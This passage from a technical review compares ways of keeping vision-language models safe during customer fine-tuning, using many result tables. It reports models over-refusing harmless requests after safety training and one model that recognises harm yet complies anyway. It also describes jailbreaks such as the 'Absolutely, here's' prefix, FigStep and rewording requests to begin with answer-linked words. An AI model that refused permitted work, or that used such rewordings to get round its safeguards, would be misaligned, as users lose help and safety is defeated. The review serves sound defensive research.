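| Visual instruction tuning only | 58.7% | 97.3% | 25.3% | 61.1% |
| Mixed with VLGuard | 51.1% | 8.0% | 27.8% | 60.9% |
| VLGuard afterwards | 1.0% | 1.1% | 92.8% | 39.9% |
| Text preferences afterwards | 47.7% | 89.9% | 29.5% | 59.2% |
| SPA-VL preferences afterwards | 33.9% | 21.3% | 57.0% | 57.2% |

Mixing in VLGuard prevented most of the image failures with almost no downside, but it hardly helped on text. Zong and colleagues' mixed model did much better on text, probably because its tests were easier. Those tests used plain requests with at most one fixed line added. Lee and colleagues' text average depends mostly on WildJailbreak's jailbreak prompts, and VLGuard contains nothing similar.

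Lee and colleagues' mixed Llama 2 model had a low average failure rate on images, but it still failed 39.5 percent of the time on SIUO, a test in which the picture and the text are harmless separately but dangerous together.

Training on VLGuard afterwards gave excellent safety scores, but the model refused nearly everything on XSTest. Lee and colleagues mention no ordinary data in this round, so the closest match in Zong and colleagues' work is the model trained on VLGuard alone, which also refused more than half of the harmless questions. The result is a reason to include ordinary examples in post-hoc training, but it provides little evidence about post-hoc training that already includes them.

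The loss of visual accuracy was probably smaller than it looks. For the Llama 2 model, for which Lee and colleagues list each test separately, training on VLGuard afterwards lowered accuracy from 65.3 to 60.1 percent on MMBench, from 67.1 to 64.3 on SEEDBench, and from 61.2 to 2.0 on MME. MME's questions have two possible answers, so guessing would score about 50 percent. A score of 2 suggests that the model refused or stopped answering in the expected form, rather than that it lost the ability to interpret images. The model would still be useless to a customer whose software expects "yes" or "no".

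### Learning from preferred and rejected answers

Supervised safety examples show the model only a good answer, while preference data also show it a worse one. To build the preference dataset *SPA-VL*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) searched a large web collection for images related to 53 types of harm. Google's Gemini wrote an easy question about each image, and a second Gemini model reworked it into a harder question and a harder statement. Twelve VLMs supplied answers. GPT-4V then compared two answers to each question for harmlessness and helpfulness, once in each order to reduce the effect of position.

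The preferred answer in each pair is better than the rejected one but not necessarily safe. An automatic classifier rated 11.7 percent of the preferred answers in the training set as unsafe, compared with 42.2 percent of the rejected ones.

One way to train on these pairs is direct preference optimization (DPO). For a preferred answer A and a rejected answer B, the loss is:

L = −log σ( β [ log(p(A)/p₀(A)) − log(p(B)/p₀(B)) ] )

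Here p is the probability the model now gives an answer, p₀ is the probability it gave before this training, σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the difference counts. At the start, both ratios equal 1, the bracket is 0 and the loss is 0.69. If β is 0.1 and training raises the log-probability of A by 2 and lowers that of B by 8, the bracket becomes 10 and the loss falls to 0.31. Training can reduce the loss by making A more likely, B less likely, or both.

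The rejected answers have to be unsafe enough for the model to learn from. Zhang and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5 7B on about 10,000 preference pairs whose answers came only from the three safest models, and the "Absolutely, here's" attack still succeeded 65.4 percent of the time. When the answers came from all twelve models, it succeeded 6.5 percent of the time.

Preference training needed far more data than VLGuard. On Zhang and colleagues' own test of 265 harmful questions, the share of unsafe answers fell from 43.4 percent after DPO on 100 pairs to 26.0 percent after 1,000, 1.9 percent after 5,000 and 0.4 percent after 10,000. The size of such improvements also depends on how safety is measured. For the untreated model, Zhang and colleagues report an attack success rate of 98.1 percent on AdvBench's plain requests, while Zong and colleagues report 6.5 percent. Their prompts or scoring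 must have differed a lot.

The evidence on helpfulness is also mixed. Zhang and colleagues' model scored better on general helpfulness as the data grew, from 51 with 100 pairs to 70 with 90,000. But Lee and colleagues found that training on SPA-VL more than doubled refusals of harmless XSTest questions. These findings are compatible because a model may write better answers to ordinary requests and still refuse harmless questions that sound dangerous.

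Training time also matters to providers. Lee and colleagues needed about one hour for supervised safety training and 18 hours for preference training on the same four GPUs. A provider would find it hard to justify the extra time for each customer, at least when a supervised set with enough ordinary data gives similar safety.

### Replay in text-only models

Continual learning is the study of how to train a model on one task after another without losing its ability to do the earlier ones. One standard technique is replay, which keeps some examples from the old task and trains on them along with the new ones. Mixed fine-tuning is replay with safety alignment as the old task and the customer's task as the new one.

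Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, tested this on text-only models in the order a fine-tuning service would follow. They first aligned Llama 2 7B on 10,000 examples, half of them harmful requests with refusals and half harmless requests that sound dangerous. Then they used LoRA to train it on 5,000 math problems, 5,000 film-review sentences or 10,000 coding tasks. For the methods that use stored safety examples, they supplied a number of those examples equal to 5 percent of the task data.

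Dark Experience Replay (DER), the method they recommend, stores more than the examples. For each safety prompt x it also keeps the aligned model's logits z, the scores for every possible next token before the model converts them into probabilities. Training then minimizes:

L = L_task + λ · average of ‖f(x) − z‖²

where f(x) is the current model's logits. A refusal text shows only which word came next. The logits also show how the aligned model ranked every alternative, so they describe its behavior in much more detail.

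Learning without Forgetting (LwF) stores no safety examples. It keeps the model's last hidden states on the customer's data close to those of the aligned model. A-GEM stores safety examples and checks training steps against them. If a step would raise the loss on those examples, A-GEM removes the part of the step responsible. The table gives results for math. In the contaminated setting, 10 percent of the data was harmful.

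| Method | Attack success, clean data | Attack success, contaminated data | Harmless requests refused, contaminated data | Math accuracy, clean data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0% | 76.7% | 1.3% | 24.8% |
| Added safety examples (SafeInstr) | not reported | 5.8% | not reported | not reported |
| DER | 0.5% | 2.3% | 14.4% | 22.0% |
| LwF | 2.7% | 2.7% | 3.0% | 20.4% |
| A-GEM | 0.9% | 16.6% | not reported | 22.6% |

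Fine-tuning on even the clean math problems removed most of the model's safety. DER preserved nearly all of it but lowered accuracy by 2.8 points. The drop was 1.0 points on film reviews and 1.8 points on code. SafeInstr, which just mixes safety examples into the training data, came fairly close to DER on contaminated data. DER remained effective when the harmful fraction rose to 30 percent, with an attack success rate of 4.8 percent.

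LwF seems to offer low attack success with few needless refusals, but its attack success rates for clean and contaminated data are identical to the decimal on all three tasks, which may be a copying error. The attack success rate also jumped to 55.6 percent when 20 percent of the data was harmful.

DER's results alone don't show how much of the effect comes from seeing the safety prompts again and how much from matching the logits. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026) separates the two while training a model on code, German summaries and science questions in turn. DER's formula isn't specific to text, so a provider could store a VLM's logits for VLGuard's images in the same way. However, Alssum and colleagues tested no images, so it is unclear whether DER would work as well with them.

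### When the provider lacks the original safety data

A company that fine-tunes an open model usually doesn't have the examples its developer used for alignment. For text models, *GR-SAP* (2026) proposes sampling a set of prompts, having the aligned model answer them, and mixing the results into the fine-tuning data as a substitute. Since the answers are the model's own, training on them should change its behavior less than training on refusals written by GPT-4V. But any unsafe answers also go into the training set unless the company removes them. For a VLM, the company would also need images, and it could use those from VLGuard.

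A model can also learn safety from a different model. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) trains Qwen2.5-VL-3B on VLGuard and ordinary visual examples, while also having it write answers to text safety prompts and learn from a teacher model's assessment of them. The paper then measures safety on VLGuard before and after further fine-tuning on ScienceQA, to mimic a customer fine-tuning the model after its safety training.

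### Sample size, repetition and format

A small number of safety examples can be effective. On contaminated math data, Alssum and colleagues reduced the number of safety examples for DER from 250 to 50, or 1 percent of the dataset, and attack success rose only from 2.3 to 3.5 percent. But for a customer with 500 photographs, 1 percent would be five examples, too few to include one from each of VLGuard's nine subcategories of harm. A provider would do better to set a minimum number of safety examples as well as a percentage.

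With a small set, the model also sees the same examples repeatedly. Over three epochs it sees the same 50 refusals three times, and it is more likely to memorize their wording if the provider samples them more often to raise their share. Alssum and colleagues tried Refresh Learning, which counters such memorization by briefly unlearning before each update. It reduced attack success to 0.2 percent on math and film reviews, but accuracy on film reviews fell by 8.1 points. Drawing different examples from a larger pool for each epoch would be a simpler precaution, though they did not test it.

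The safety examples should also resemble the requests the finished model will receive. Li and colleagues describe a later dataset, Robust-VLGuard, that is meant to help against noisy images as well as jailbreaks, which would suit customers with poor photographs. The format of the examples matters too when the customer wants something other than sentences. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) studies models that locate an object in a picture and return its position. Adding safety examples in both this format and ordinary question-and-answer format to the training data made Qwen3-VL-8B refuse more harmful requests of each kind.

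Software that expects coordinates may fail when it receives a written refusal. The paper therefore also trains a version that refuses with a fixed placeholder in the normal output format. A provider that uses such placeholders has to make its keyword tests count them as refusals.

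## Do safety examples teach recognition of harm or only refusal?

VLMs refuse harmful requests that include images far more often after training on VLGuard, but this could have several causes. The model may have become better at recognizing harm, or it may have recognized harm all along and become more willing to refuse. It may also have learned to refuse when it detects a surface feature shared by the refused training examples, such as a particular word. A model that relies on such a feature will answer harmful requests that lack it and refuse harmless ones that contain it.

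Most researchers who have studied this question tested a VLM after safety training, without fine-tuning it on a customer's data in between. Their results concern what the model learns from safety examples, but don't show whether it retains this after later training.

### Refusals without harmful requests

Wang and colleagues, who attribute failures on images to a learned habit of complying, first changed VLGuard one feature at a time. In one version they left out its harmless questions. In others they replaced its images with random ordinary ones or cut each refusal to one sentence. They trained LLaVA-1.5 7B with LoRA on each version, mixed with 5,000 ordinary samples from the model's original training data.

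Attack success on MM-SafetyBench, whose harmful requests put the key words inside a picture, fell from 96.4 percent to 0.2 percent or less with every version, and no FigStep attacks succeeded. Results were similar for three other models, except that a LLaVA-NeXT model built on Llama 3 still answered 38.4 percent of FigStep requests after training with swapped images.

Leaving out the 5,000 ordinary samples had a larger effect, as Zong and colleagues had also found. The 7B model refused 48.0 percent of XSTest's harmless questions without those samples, compared with 22.8 percent when they were included.

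To train the model to refuse harmless medical questions, the researchers took one question from each of 2,000 conversations about medical images in the LLaVA-Med dataset and replaced its answer with "I'm sorry, but I cannot assist with your request". They added 5,000 ordinary samples, so refusals made up 28.6 percent of the data.

| Training of LLaVA-1.5 7B | Attack success, MM-SafetyBench | Attack success, FigStep | Harmful XSTest questions refused | Harmless XSTest questions refused |
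|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 96.4% | 100.0% | 75.5% | 8.0% |
| VLGuard | 0.2% | 0.0% | 96.5% | 22.8% |
| Refused medical questions | 5.6% | 0.2% | 82.0% | 9.6% |

The model refused nearly all the image attacks but only 0.1 percent of 1,000 samples from LLaVA's own training data. If it had learned only how often to refuse, it would have refused about 29 percent of each. The difference supports Wang and colleagues' view that the model could already recognize harm, as does its response when asked about an image with the phrase "purchase illegal drugs". It added a relevant reason to its refusal, although the refusals it was trained on contained no reasons.

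A different explanation is that the model learned to refuse whatever looked unlike the ordinary samples. Some evidence supports this. On MMInstruct, a separate set of harmless instructions, the refusal rate rose from 0 to 11.6 percent, compared with 1.0 percent after VLGuard training. Wang and colleagues suspect that LLaVA-Med's many requests to describe an image taught the model to refuse such requests in general. But 11.6 percent is far below the 94 percent refusal rate on MM-SafetyBench, so unfamiliarity probably explains only a small part of the result.

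The smaller gain on text also appeared in other models. On XSTest's harmful questions, Yi-VL-6B refused 67.0 percent after this training and 93.0 percent after VLGuard. A LLaVA-NeXT model built on Mistral refused 65.5 and 89.5 percent, respectively. Curated harmful examples seem to have taught these models something about text that bare refusals did not.

The method also needs a large share of refusals. When Wang and colleagues made such examples 2 percent of the data (about 13,000 examples) in the full visual instruction tuning of LLaVA-1.5, MM-SafetyBench attacks still succeeded 58.9 percent of the time and FigStep attacks 99.4 percent. Raising the share to 5 percent did not help. Zong and colleagues had reduced FigStep's success rate to zero at the same stage with VLGuard, which made up less than half a percent of their data. Curated examples therefore appear to work in much smaller amounts,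 although a short round of training with many plain refusals can achieve most of the same effect on image attacks.

### Words that predict refusal

In *Safety Mirage*, Chen, Yao and colleagues (2025) found a surface feature in VLGuard by counting the first words of its instructions. More than 80 percent of the harmless instructions that receive an answer begin with "what", while only harmful instructions begin with "share".

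An invented dataset shows why this matters. It contains 500 harmful requests with refusals and 500 harmless requests with answers.

| First word | Harmful, refused | Harmless, answered |
|---|---|---|
| "What" | 20 | 430 |
| "Share" | 280 | 5 |
| Any other | 200 | 65 |

A model can get 910 of the 1,000 examples right by answering every request that begins with "What" and refusing all others, without using the image or the rest of the request. Training reinforces any feature that predicts the reply, and the first word is much easier to learn than what counts as harm.

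Most models would use both kinds of evidence. Suppose one adds them up like a simple classifier:

log-odds of refusal = ln(harmful count ÷ harmless count for the first word) + evidence from the rest of the request

Suppose the rest of the request contributes +2 if it is harmful and −2 if it is harmless. With a neutral first word, the model refuses 88 percent of harmful requests and 12 percent of harmless ones. If a harmful request begins with "What", the sum is −3.1 + 2 = −1.1, and the chance of refusal drops to about 26 percent. If a harmless request begins with "Share", the sum is 4.0 − 2 = 2.0, and the chance of refusal rises to about 88 percent. The model does recognize harm, but these first words have a larger effect on whether it refuses.

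Chen and colleagues found that a LLaVA-1.5 7B model trained with VLGuard mixed into its data could be led to answer harmful requests and refuse harmless ones by changing how the requests began. Attacks using VLGuard's harmful requests succeeded 0.2 percent of the time with the original wording. The success rate rose to about 25 percent when they reworded each request once to begin with a word linked to answers, and to 55.0 percent when they tried three rewordings and counted the attack as successful if any of them worked. Rewordings without the word had little effect. Giving harmless requests an opening linked to refusals raised the refusal rate from 4.5 to 91.8 percent.

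A near-zero attack success rate is weak evidence of safety when the test requests are worded like the training data, because the model may have learned to refuse certain wordings without recognizing harm. A customer's data could also teach the model to answer based on wording. If all 5,000 dog photographs come with an instruction that begins with "Name", the model may learn to answer any request that begins that way. To prevent this, the provider could vary the wording so that each common opening appears equally often in harmful and harmless examples.

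### Unlearning instead of refusal labels

Machine unlearning is training meant to remove the influence of particular data from a model. Chen and colleagues adapted two unlearning methods for text models, which need no written refusals. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) scrambles the model's internal state when it receives a harmful request:

L_harmful = average of ‖h(x) − c·v‖²

Here h(x) is the hidden state at a chosen layer for harmful input x (a request joined to a harmful answer), v is a random vector, and c sets its length. Negative preference optimization (NPO) lowers the probability the model assigns to the harmful data:

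L_harmful = average of −(2/β) log σ( −β log(p(x)/p₀(x)) )

This resembles the DPO loss with only the rejected answer, and p, p₀, β and σ have the same roles as in DPO. Both methods add a loss on VLGuard's harmless examples to preserve normal answers. The table shows results for LLaVA-1.5 7B on VLGuard's test requests, with up to three rewordings for the harmful requests and one for the harmless ones.

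| Training | Attack success, original wording | Attack success, reworded | Harmless refused, original wording | Harmless refused, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 64.3% | 90.3% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| VLGuard refusals, mixed | 0.2% | 55.0% | 4.5% | 91.8% |
| NPO | 2.5% | 12.9% | 2.5% | 11.7% |
| RMU | 1.3% | 10.2% | 1.3% | 7.6% |

With RMU, accuracy on visual tasks fell slightly, from 78.5 to 77.0 percent on VQAv2, a general test of visual question answering, and from 69.5 to 67.7 percent on ScienceQA.

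However, the unlearned models often avoided harm without refusing. With the original wording, the RMU model refused only 4.8 percent of harmful requests and gave an irrelevant answer to 94.0 percent. For NPO, the figures were 51.1 and 46.4 percent. An irrelevant answer does no direct harm, but the user can't tell from it that the model has declined.

It also makes the figures for harmless requests hard to interpret. If a harmless request with the wrong opening word triggered RMU's scrambling, the model would probably write something irrelevant, which would not count as a refusal. Chen and colleagues report irrelevant answers only for harmful requests. Unlearning also doesn't remove the pattern in the words, since the provider still has to sort examples into harmful and harmless, and "share" still appears only in the harmful ones. RMU greatly reduces attack success, but the evidence that it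 avoids needless failures on harmless requests is incomplete.

### Over-refusal on MOSSBench

MOSSBench contains 300 harmless requests with pictures that may make a model suspect danger. *SafeGRPO* (Rong, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that VLGuard training raised Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking's refusal rate on these requests from 21 to 95 percent. The researchers trained the language backbone for three epochs and kept the encoder and projector frozen. The 4B version's refusal rate rose from 27.0 to 98.3 percent.

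*Rethinking Bottlenecks in Safety Fine-Tuning of Vision Language Models* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar jump for InternVL2.5-8B, a model from a different family.

| Model | Safety training | Harmless MOSSBench requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-8B | None | 5.7% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | VLGuard | 87.3% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | Text-only safety data | 26.7% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | Two-image data with reasons (MIRage) | 20.3% |
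| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | None | 21.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | VLGuard | 95.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | Safety reasoning (Think-in-Safety) | 64.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | Rule-based rewards (SafeGRPO) | 20.0% |

The Qwen model also did much worse on ordinary tasks. Its average on five general visual tests fell from 78.0 to 16.9 percent, and it scored 5.6 percent on ScienceQA, a multiple-choice test, which is well below chance. Rong and colleagues attribute this partly to the model abandoning the required answer format. Qwen3-VL-Thinking writes out its reasoning before it answers, but VLGuard's short replies contain no reasoning. Ding and colleagues had avoided such models in their main experiments because they thought this mismatch could make a model's behavior collapse when it was trained directly on VLGuard.

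InternVL2.5-8B does not have this problem and still refused 87.3 percent, so the format cannot be the whole explanation. Ding and colleagues used VLGuard's 2,000 refusals and 1,000 harmless answers, with no other ordinary data. Neither group reports a MOSSBench figure for VLGuard mixed with a stated amount of ordinary data. These figures, like Lee and colleagues', therefore probably overstate the over-refusal that a well-balanced mixture would cause.

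### Refusals that give reasons

Ding and colleagues argued that models over-refuse because VLGuard's replies to harmful requests nearly all begin with an apology. They had a larger model, InternVL2.5-78B, rewrite the 2,000 refusals so that each explained why the request was unsafe before giving a safe response.

Ding and colleagues also built the Multi-Image Safety dataset (MIS), with 4,000 training examples and 2,185 test examples, each with one instruction and two pictures. The danger often comes from the combination. In one test example, a picture of a camera and a picture of a bedroom together suggest illegal surveillance. For the training examples, the larger model described both pictures, identified the risk and wrote a safe response. The MIRage method trains a model on these examples plus 500 ordinary ones.

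Fine-tuning InternVL2.5-8B with MIRage cut the success rate of attacks on the easier part of the MIS test from 80.1 to 0.2 percent. The training and test examples came from the same process, so results on other tests are better evidence of whether the model recognizes harm. On SIUO, which also tests dangerous combinations, the share of safe answers rose from 24.9 to 71.3 percent.

MSSBench is even more useful because it pairs each question with one picture that makes it safe and another that makes it dangerous. A model that refuses r% of questions at random gets r% of the dangerous cases and (100 − r)% of the safe cases right, so its two scores add up to 100. The last column of the table subtracts 100 from the sum of each model's two scores to roughly measure how well it separates safe cases from dangerous ones.

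| Training of InternVL2.5-8B | Dangerous cases correct | Safe cases correct | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0% | 99.7% | 2.7 |
| VLGuard | 60.3% | 63.3% | 23.7 |
| VLGuard with reasons | 35.4% | 88.3% | 23.8 |
| MIRage | 40.0% | 87.7% | 27.7 |
| MIRage with apologies instead of reasons | 72.7% | 43.7% | 16.3 |
| MIRage with text only | 14.7% | 99.0% | 13.7 |

Ding and colleagues say that the success of the model trained on VLGuard on dangerous cases does not come from recognizing harmful intent, since the model also refused nearly half of the safe questions when they came with a blank white image. Yet it separated dangerous cases from safe ones far better than the untrained model did. Adding reasons to VLGuard made the model refuse less but did not improve this separation, which fell from 26.4 to 14.2 with Qwen2-VL-7B. Reasons therefore seem to make a model less quick to refuse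 but not reliably better at recognizing danger.

The results for the MIRage variants are more favorable. Replacing the reasons with apologies reduced separation from 27.7 to 16.3, although safe answers on SIUO fell only from 71.3 to 68.3 percent. Removing the pictures cut safe answers on SIUO to 37.7 percent. The pictures mattered most for catching danger, while the reasons mattered most for answering harmless questions. This fits Wang and colleagues' finding that short refusals stop attacks as well as long ones, because they mainly measured attack success. MIRage's score on safe cases may be slightly too low, since MSSBench marks some helpful answers as wrong if they include a warning.

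Reasons don't always prevent over-refusal. Think-in-Safety also trains a model on written safety reasoning, and the Qwen model still refused 64.0 percent of MOSSBench after it. Rong and colleagues' own method, SafeGRPO, rewards the model for correct judgments instead of having it imitate written ones. They took 3,000 examples, mostly from VLGuard and SPA-VL, and had GPT-5 label the image, the text and their combination as safe or unsafe. The model writes the same three labels before it answers, and a fixed rule scores the result:

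R = F × (0.5·T + 0.5·B)

F is 1 if the output has the right format and 0 otherwise. T, the score for the labels, is 0 if the label for the combination is wrong, and otherwise 0.5 plus 0.25 for each of the other two labels that is right. B is 1 only if the combination label is right and the model refuses an unsafe request or answers a safe one. If the model mislabels the image but gets everything else right, it earns 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.875. If it refuses a harmless request, B is 0, so refusing everything is a poor strategy.

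SafeGRPO raised the model's safety score on FigStep from 84.4 to 99.6 out of 100 and left its refusal rate on MOSSBench almost unchanged at 20.0 percent. The model's average on the five visual tests rose slightly, from 78.0 to 78.8 percent. These are the best results in the comparison, but SafeGRPO has to generate and score eight responses per prompt. A provider would therefore more plausibly use it once, when aligning the base model, than for every customer.

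### How many harmless examples?

Adding more harmless examples is simpler than rewriting the refusals. HoliSafe, which introduces a dataset of 10,215 safety examples that combine safe and unsafe images and text, tests how many harmless examples to add. It varies the number of ordinary LLaVA samples while training LLaVA-1.5 7B with LoRA and a small extra network that classifies harmful images.

| Ordinary samples added | Average attack success | Harmless requests refused |
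|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.4% | 1.0% |
| 5,000 | 14.1% | 0.6% |
| 10,000 | 15.4% | 0.3% |
| 15,000 | 19.2% | 0.1% |

The developers chose 10,000, which makes the two kinds of data about equal in number. On these figures alone, the choice is hard to justify because it raised attack success by 5 points to avoid refusals that were already rare. But the harmless test requests came from HoliSafe's own benchmark, which probably resembles its training data. VLGuard-trained models also do well on VLGuard's own harmless requests, yet they refuse most of MOSSBench. A provider should choose the balance using harmless requests from a different source, preferably including some from the customer's field.

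### From answering questions to pointing at objects

If safety examples taught a model to recognize harm in general, it should also refuse harmful requests for a different kind of output. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* tests this with 15,401 pairs of requests. The requests in each pair share a picture and a harmful question, but one asks for an answer in words and the other for the position of a person or object. For example, one pair asks the model to say or show where in a room someone could use drugs unnoticed.

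All five VLMs in the study, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, refused a smaller share of the requests for a position than of the other requests. On questions that invite a stereotype about people in a picture, VisionReasoner-7B refused 86.1 percent of the other requests but only 0.6 percent of the position requests. Its written reasoning favored refusing 64.5 percent of the position requests, yet it gave a position in more than 99 percent of cases, so it often recognized the harm and complied anyway.

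The researchers then trained Qwen3-VL-8B's language backbone on different mixtures. Each contained ordinary pointing examples to preserve that skill. The full mixture also had harmless requests of both kinds, many paired with correct answers the model had given before training. The harmful requests in the first two columns of figures resemble the training data, while those in the third concern physical danger around robots, which the training data did not cover.

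| Safety examples | Harmful questions refused | Harmful pointing refused | Harmful robot pointing refused | Harmless MOSSBench requests refused | Pointing accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 78.0% | 9.7% | 4.9% | 15.3% | 65.5% |
| Questions and pointing | 92.9% | 96.5% | 68.9% | 24.7% | 65.4% |
| Questions only | 86.5% | 1.8% | 3.0% | 27.3% | 65.9% |
| Pointing only | 95.6% | 94.2% | 71.3% | 55.0% | 68.2% |

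Teaching the model to refuse harmful pointing requests also made it refuse harmful questions, but the effect did not run the other way. After training on question refusals, harmful pointing requests succeeded slightly more often. The comparison isn't quite even, because the questions-only mixture had 20 refusals and the pointing-only mixture had 100. The researchers argue that 20 were enough to raise refusals of questions, so the smaller number cannot fully explain why they didn't carry over to pointing. That is plausible, but a run with 100 question refusals would have settled it.

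The effect of the harmless examples also depended on their format. Without harmless questions in the mixture, over-refusal on MOSSBench rose to 55.0 percent, even though the model was trained on many harmless pointing requests. When the researchers removed the harmless requests that resembled the harmful ones, the model refused every harmless pointing request in their test of social bias. When they removed all examples with correct positions, pointing accuracy fell to 6.7 percent.

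If a customer wants the model to output coordinates, labels or form fields, the provider should add refusals in that format to the training data. It should also add harmless requests, some in that format and some as ordinary questions.

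## Does freezing or regularizing the language backbone preserve safety?

Instead of adding safety examples, or as well as adding them, a provider can limit how much the customer's training changes the language backbone. It has three options:

- *Freeze the whole backbone* and train only the projector.
- *Freeze selected layers*, usually those that matter most for refusal, and train the rest.
- *Let all weights change under a penalty* that grows as the model departs from its aligned state. Adding such a penalty is a form of regularization.

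Freezing the whole backbone keeps every refusal of a text request, but it does not guarantee refusals of requests with images, and it may leave the model unable to learn the customer's task. In a test on VLMs, freezing selected layers preserved some refusals of text requests. Some regularization penalties preserved far more, but those results come from text-only models.

### Why frozen weights do not guarantee safety on images

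When a user sends text without an image, the VLM does not use its encoder or projector. If training left the backbone unchanged, the model computes exactly the same probabilities as before:

p_after(answer | text) = p_before(answer | text)

This holds for any customer data, including hostile data, as long as the provider keeps the same system prompt and sampling settings.

When the prompt includes an image, the answer also depends on the output of the projector, which training has changed. The last step of LLaVA-1.5's projector adds the same learned vector, b, to each of the image's 576 converted vectors. If fine-tuning changes b by d, all 576 vectors shift by d for every image. Training on thousands of direct answers about dogs could produce a d that makes the backbone more likely to answer, and the same d would be added to the vectors of a harmful image.

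*VILA* (2023), a study of how to build VLMs, describes training only the projector as a kind of prompt tuning, which means learning a helpful input instead of changing the model. Inputs can strongly affect refusals. Zong and colleagues' "Absolutely, here's" line made LLaVA-1.5 7B comply with most harmful requests without changing its weights. Ordinary customer data may not train the projector to weaken refusals this way, but a provider would have to test the model with images to find out.

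### What full freezing costs

The evidence on whether freezing or regularizing the language backbone reduces task performance comes from two studies. Neither measured safety or involved a customer fine-tuning a finished VLM.

The VILA researchers built VLMs from Llama 2 and varied when the backbone was trainable. They used a fairly large projector so it had enough capacity to compensate for a frozen backbone. With the backbone frozen throughout, the model averaged 13.4 on two visual question answering tests and two image captioning tests. Training the backbone during visual instruction tuning, but not during pretraining, raised the average to 66.8. Training it in both stages also gave an average of 66.8, but did better when the prompt contained four worked examples (68.8, compared with 57.6 when the backbone was trained only during instruction tuning).

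The frozen model's average rose from 13.4 to 37.5 when it received four examples. Examples show a model what kind of answer to give, so the low score without them may be partly due to answers in the wrong form. A customer fine-tuning a finished VLM should also have an easier case, because its backbone has already learned to use image vectors, while VILA's had never received an image.

VILA addresses the damage that visual training does to text skills differently, by adding a million text-only instructions to the instruction-tuning data. Visual training had lowered accuracy on MMLU, a text test of general knowledge, from 46.0 percent to about 40 percent. With the added instructions, the model scored 51.4 percent, about the same as a Llama 2 model trained on those instructions alone (51.2 percent). The researchers concluded that visual training had hidden the model's text abilities rather than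 erased them.

More recent evidence comes from robotics. In *MAPS*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) froze different parts of two vision-language-action models, which are VLMs trained to output robot movements, and tested each model on a different set of simulated tasks. The table gives success rates on tasks similar to the training data.

| Frozen part | MiniVLA-OFT on SimplerEnv | VLA-Adapter on LIBERO-90 |
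|---|---|---|
| None | 13.5% | 83.0% |
| Both image encoders | 20.0% | 92.0% |
| Whole language backbone | 0.0% | 29.0% |
| Early language layers only | 0.0% | 91.0% |

Freezing the backbone prevented one model from learning its tasks and lowered the other's score by 54 points. The loss would probably be smaller for most customers, because these models had to output motor commands, which are very different from anything a language backbone produces, whereas a dog's breed is an ordinary answer. Training only the projector may be enough for a customer who wants ordinary answers about unfamiliar images, but it is less promising for one who needs a new output format or a new kind of reasoning.

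Freezing only the early language layers improved one robot model and left the other with no successes. A provider therefore can't assume that freezing the same layers will suit every customer.

### Locating and freezing the safety layers

A narrower approach freezes only the layers that refusals depend on. Shen Li and co-authors proposed this for text-only models in 2024 and called it Safely Partial-Parameter Fine-Tuning (SPPFT).

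To look for safety layers, a researcher can give the aligned model pairs of requests, some with two harmless requests and others with one harmless and one harmful request. The researcher then compares the last-token hidden states of the two requests at each layer. If the average cosine similarity at layer 3 is 0.95 for harmless pairs and 0.94 for mixed pairs, that layer hardly distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. If the averages at layer 10 are 0.90 and 0.65, the model has begun to represent harmful requests differently. This comparison doesn't show that refusals depend on layer 10, so the researcher also needs to alter or freeze the candidate layers and see whether refusals change.

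In Llama 2 Chat 7B, SPPFT freezes layers 6 to 14. The gradient still passes through these layers to reach earlier ones, but the optimizer does not update the frozen weights. With LoRA, the provider can freeze these layers by not adding BA matrices to them.

However, training still changes the projector and layers 0 to 5, so the frozen layers receive different inputs than before. The layers after 14 can also respond differently to the frozen layers' output. Unlike freezing the whole backbone, SPPFT therefore doesn't guarantee that the model's responses to text-only prompts stay the same.

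Lee and colleagues tested SPPFT by freezing groups of layers while turning Llama 2 Chat into a VLM. Their full results are in the table.

| Frozen layers | Visual accuracy | Attack success, text | Harmless XSTest questions refused | Attack success, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.3% | 58.6% | 25.1% | 97.3% |
| 0–5 | 65.1% | 65.3% | 21.3% | 98.4% |
| 6–14 | 65.2% | 41.3% | 27.4% | 91.5% |
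| 15–31 | 48.3% | 61.6% | 26.1% | 97.9% |

Freezing layers 6 to 14 had almost no downside in this test. Visual accuracy rose slightly, and the model refused only a few more harmless questions. But the protection was modest, as SPPFT prevented only about a third of the increase in attack success on text from the original Llama 2 Chat's 10.4 percent. With Vicuna as the backbone, it prevented about a quarter of the increase, reducing attack success on text from 58.7 to 47.6 percent, and visual accuracy fell by about a point.

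The effect on image requests was weaker still, a reduction of 5.8 points for Llama 2 and 3.6 for Vicuna. Neither backbone had learned to refuse requests with images before the training, so the frozen layers had little to preserve. A finished VLM has already learned these refusals, so SPPFT might protect them better.

Whether freezing preserves safety depends on freezing the right layers. Researchers identified layers 6 to 14 using text, and refusals learned from images may depend on other layers. When Lee and colleagues trained their finished VLM on VLGuard, its hidden states for harmful questions changed most in the higher layers. Some of that change could have carried over from earlier layers, so this is only weak evidence that the higher layers matter for these refusals. Still, it is a good reason for a provider to repeat the search on its own VLM with images attached. If the search identified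 layers 15 to 31, freezing them might substantially reduce visual accuracy, which fell by 16 points when Lee and colleagues froze those layers.

### Penalizing change instead of forbidding it

A penalty lets the customer's task change any weight, but makes some changes costly:

L = L_task + λ · R

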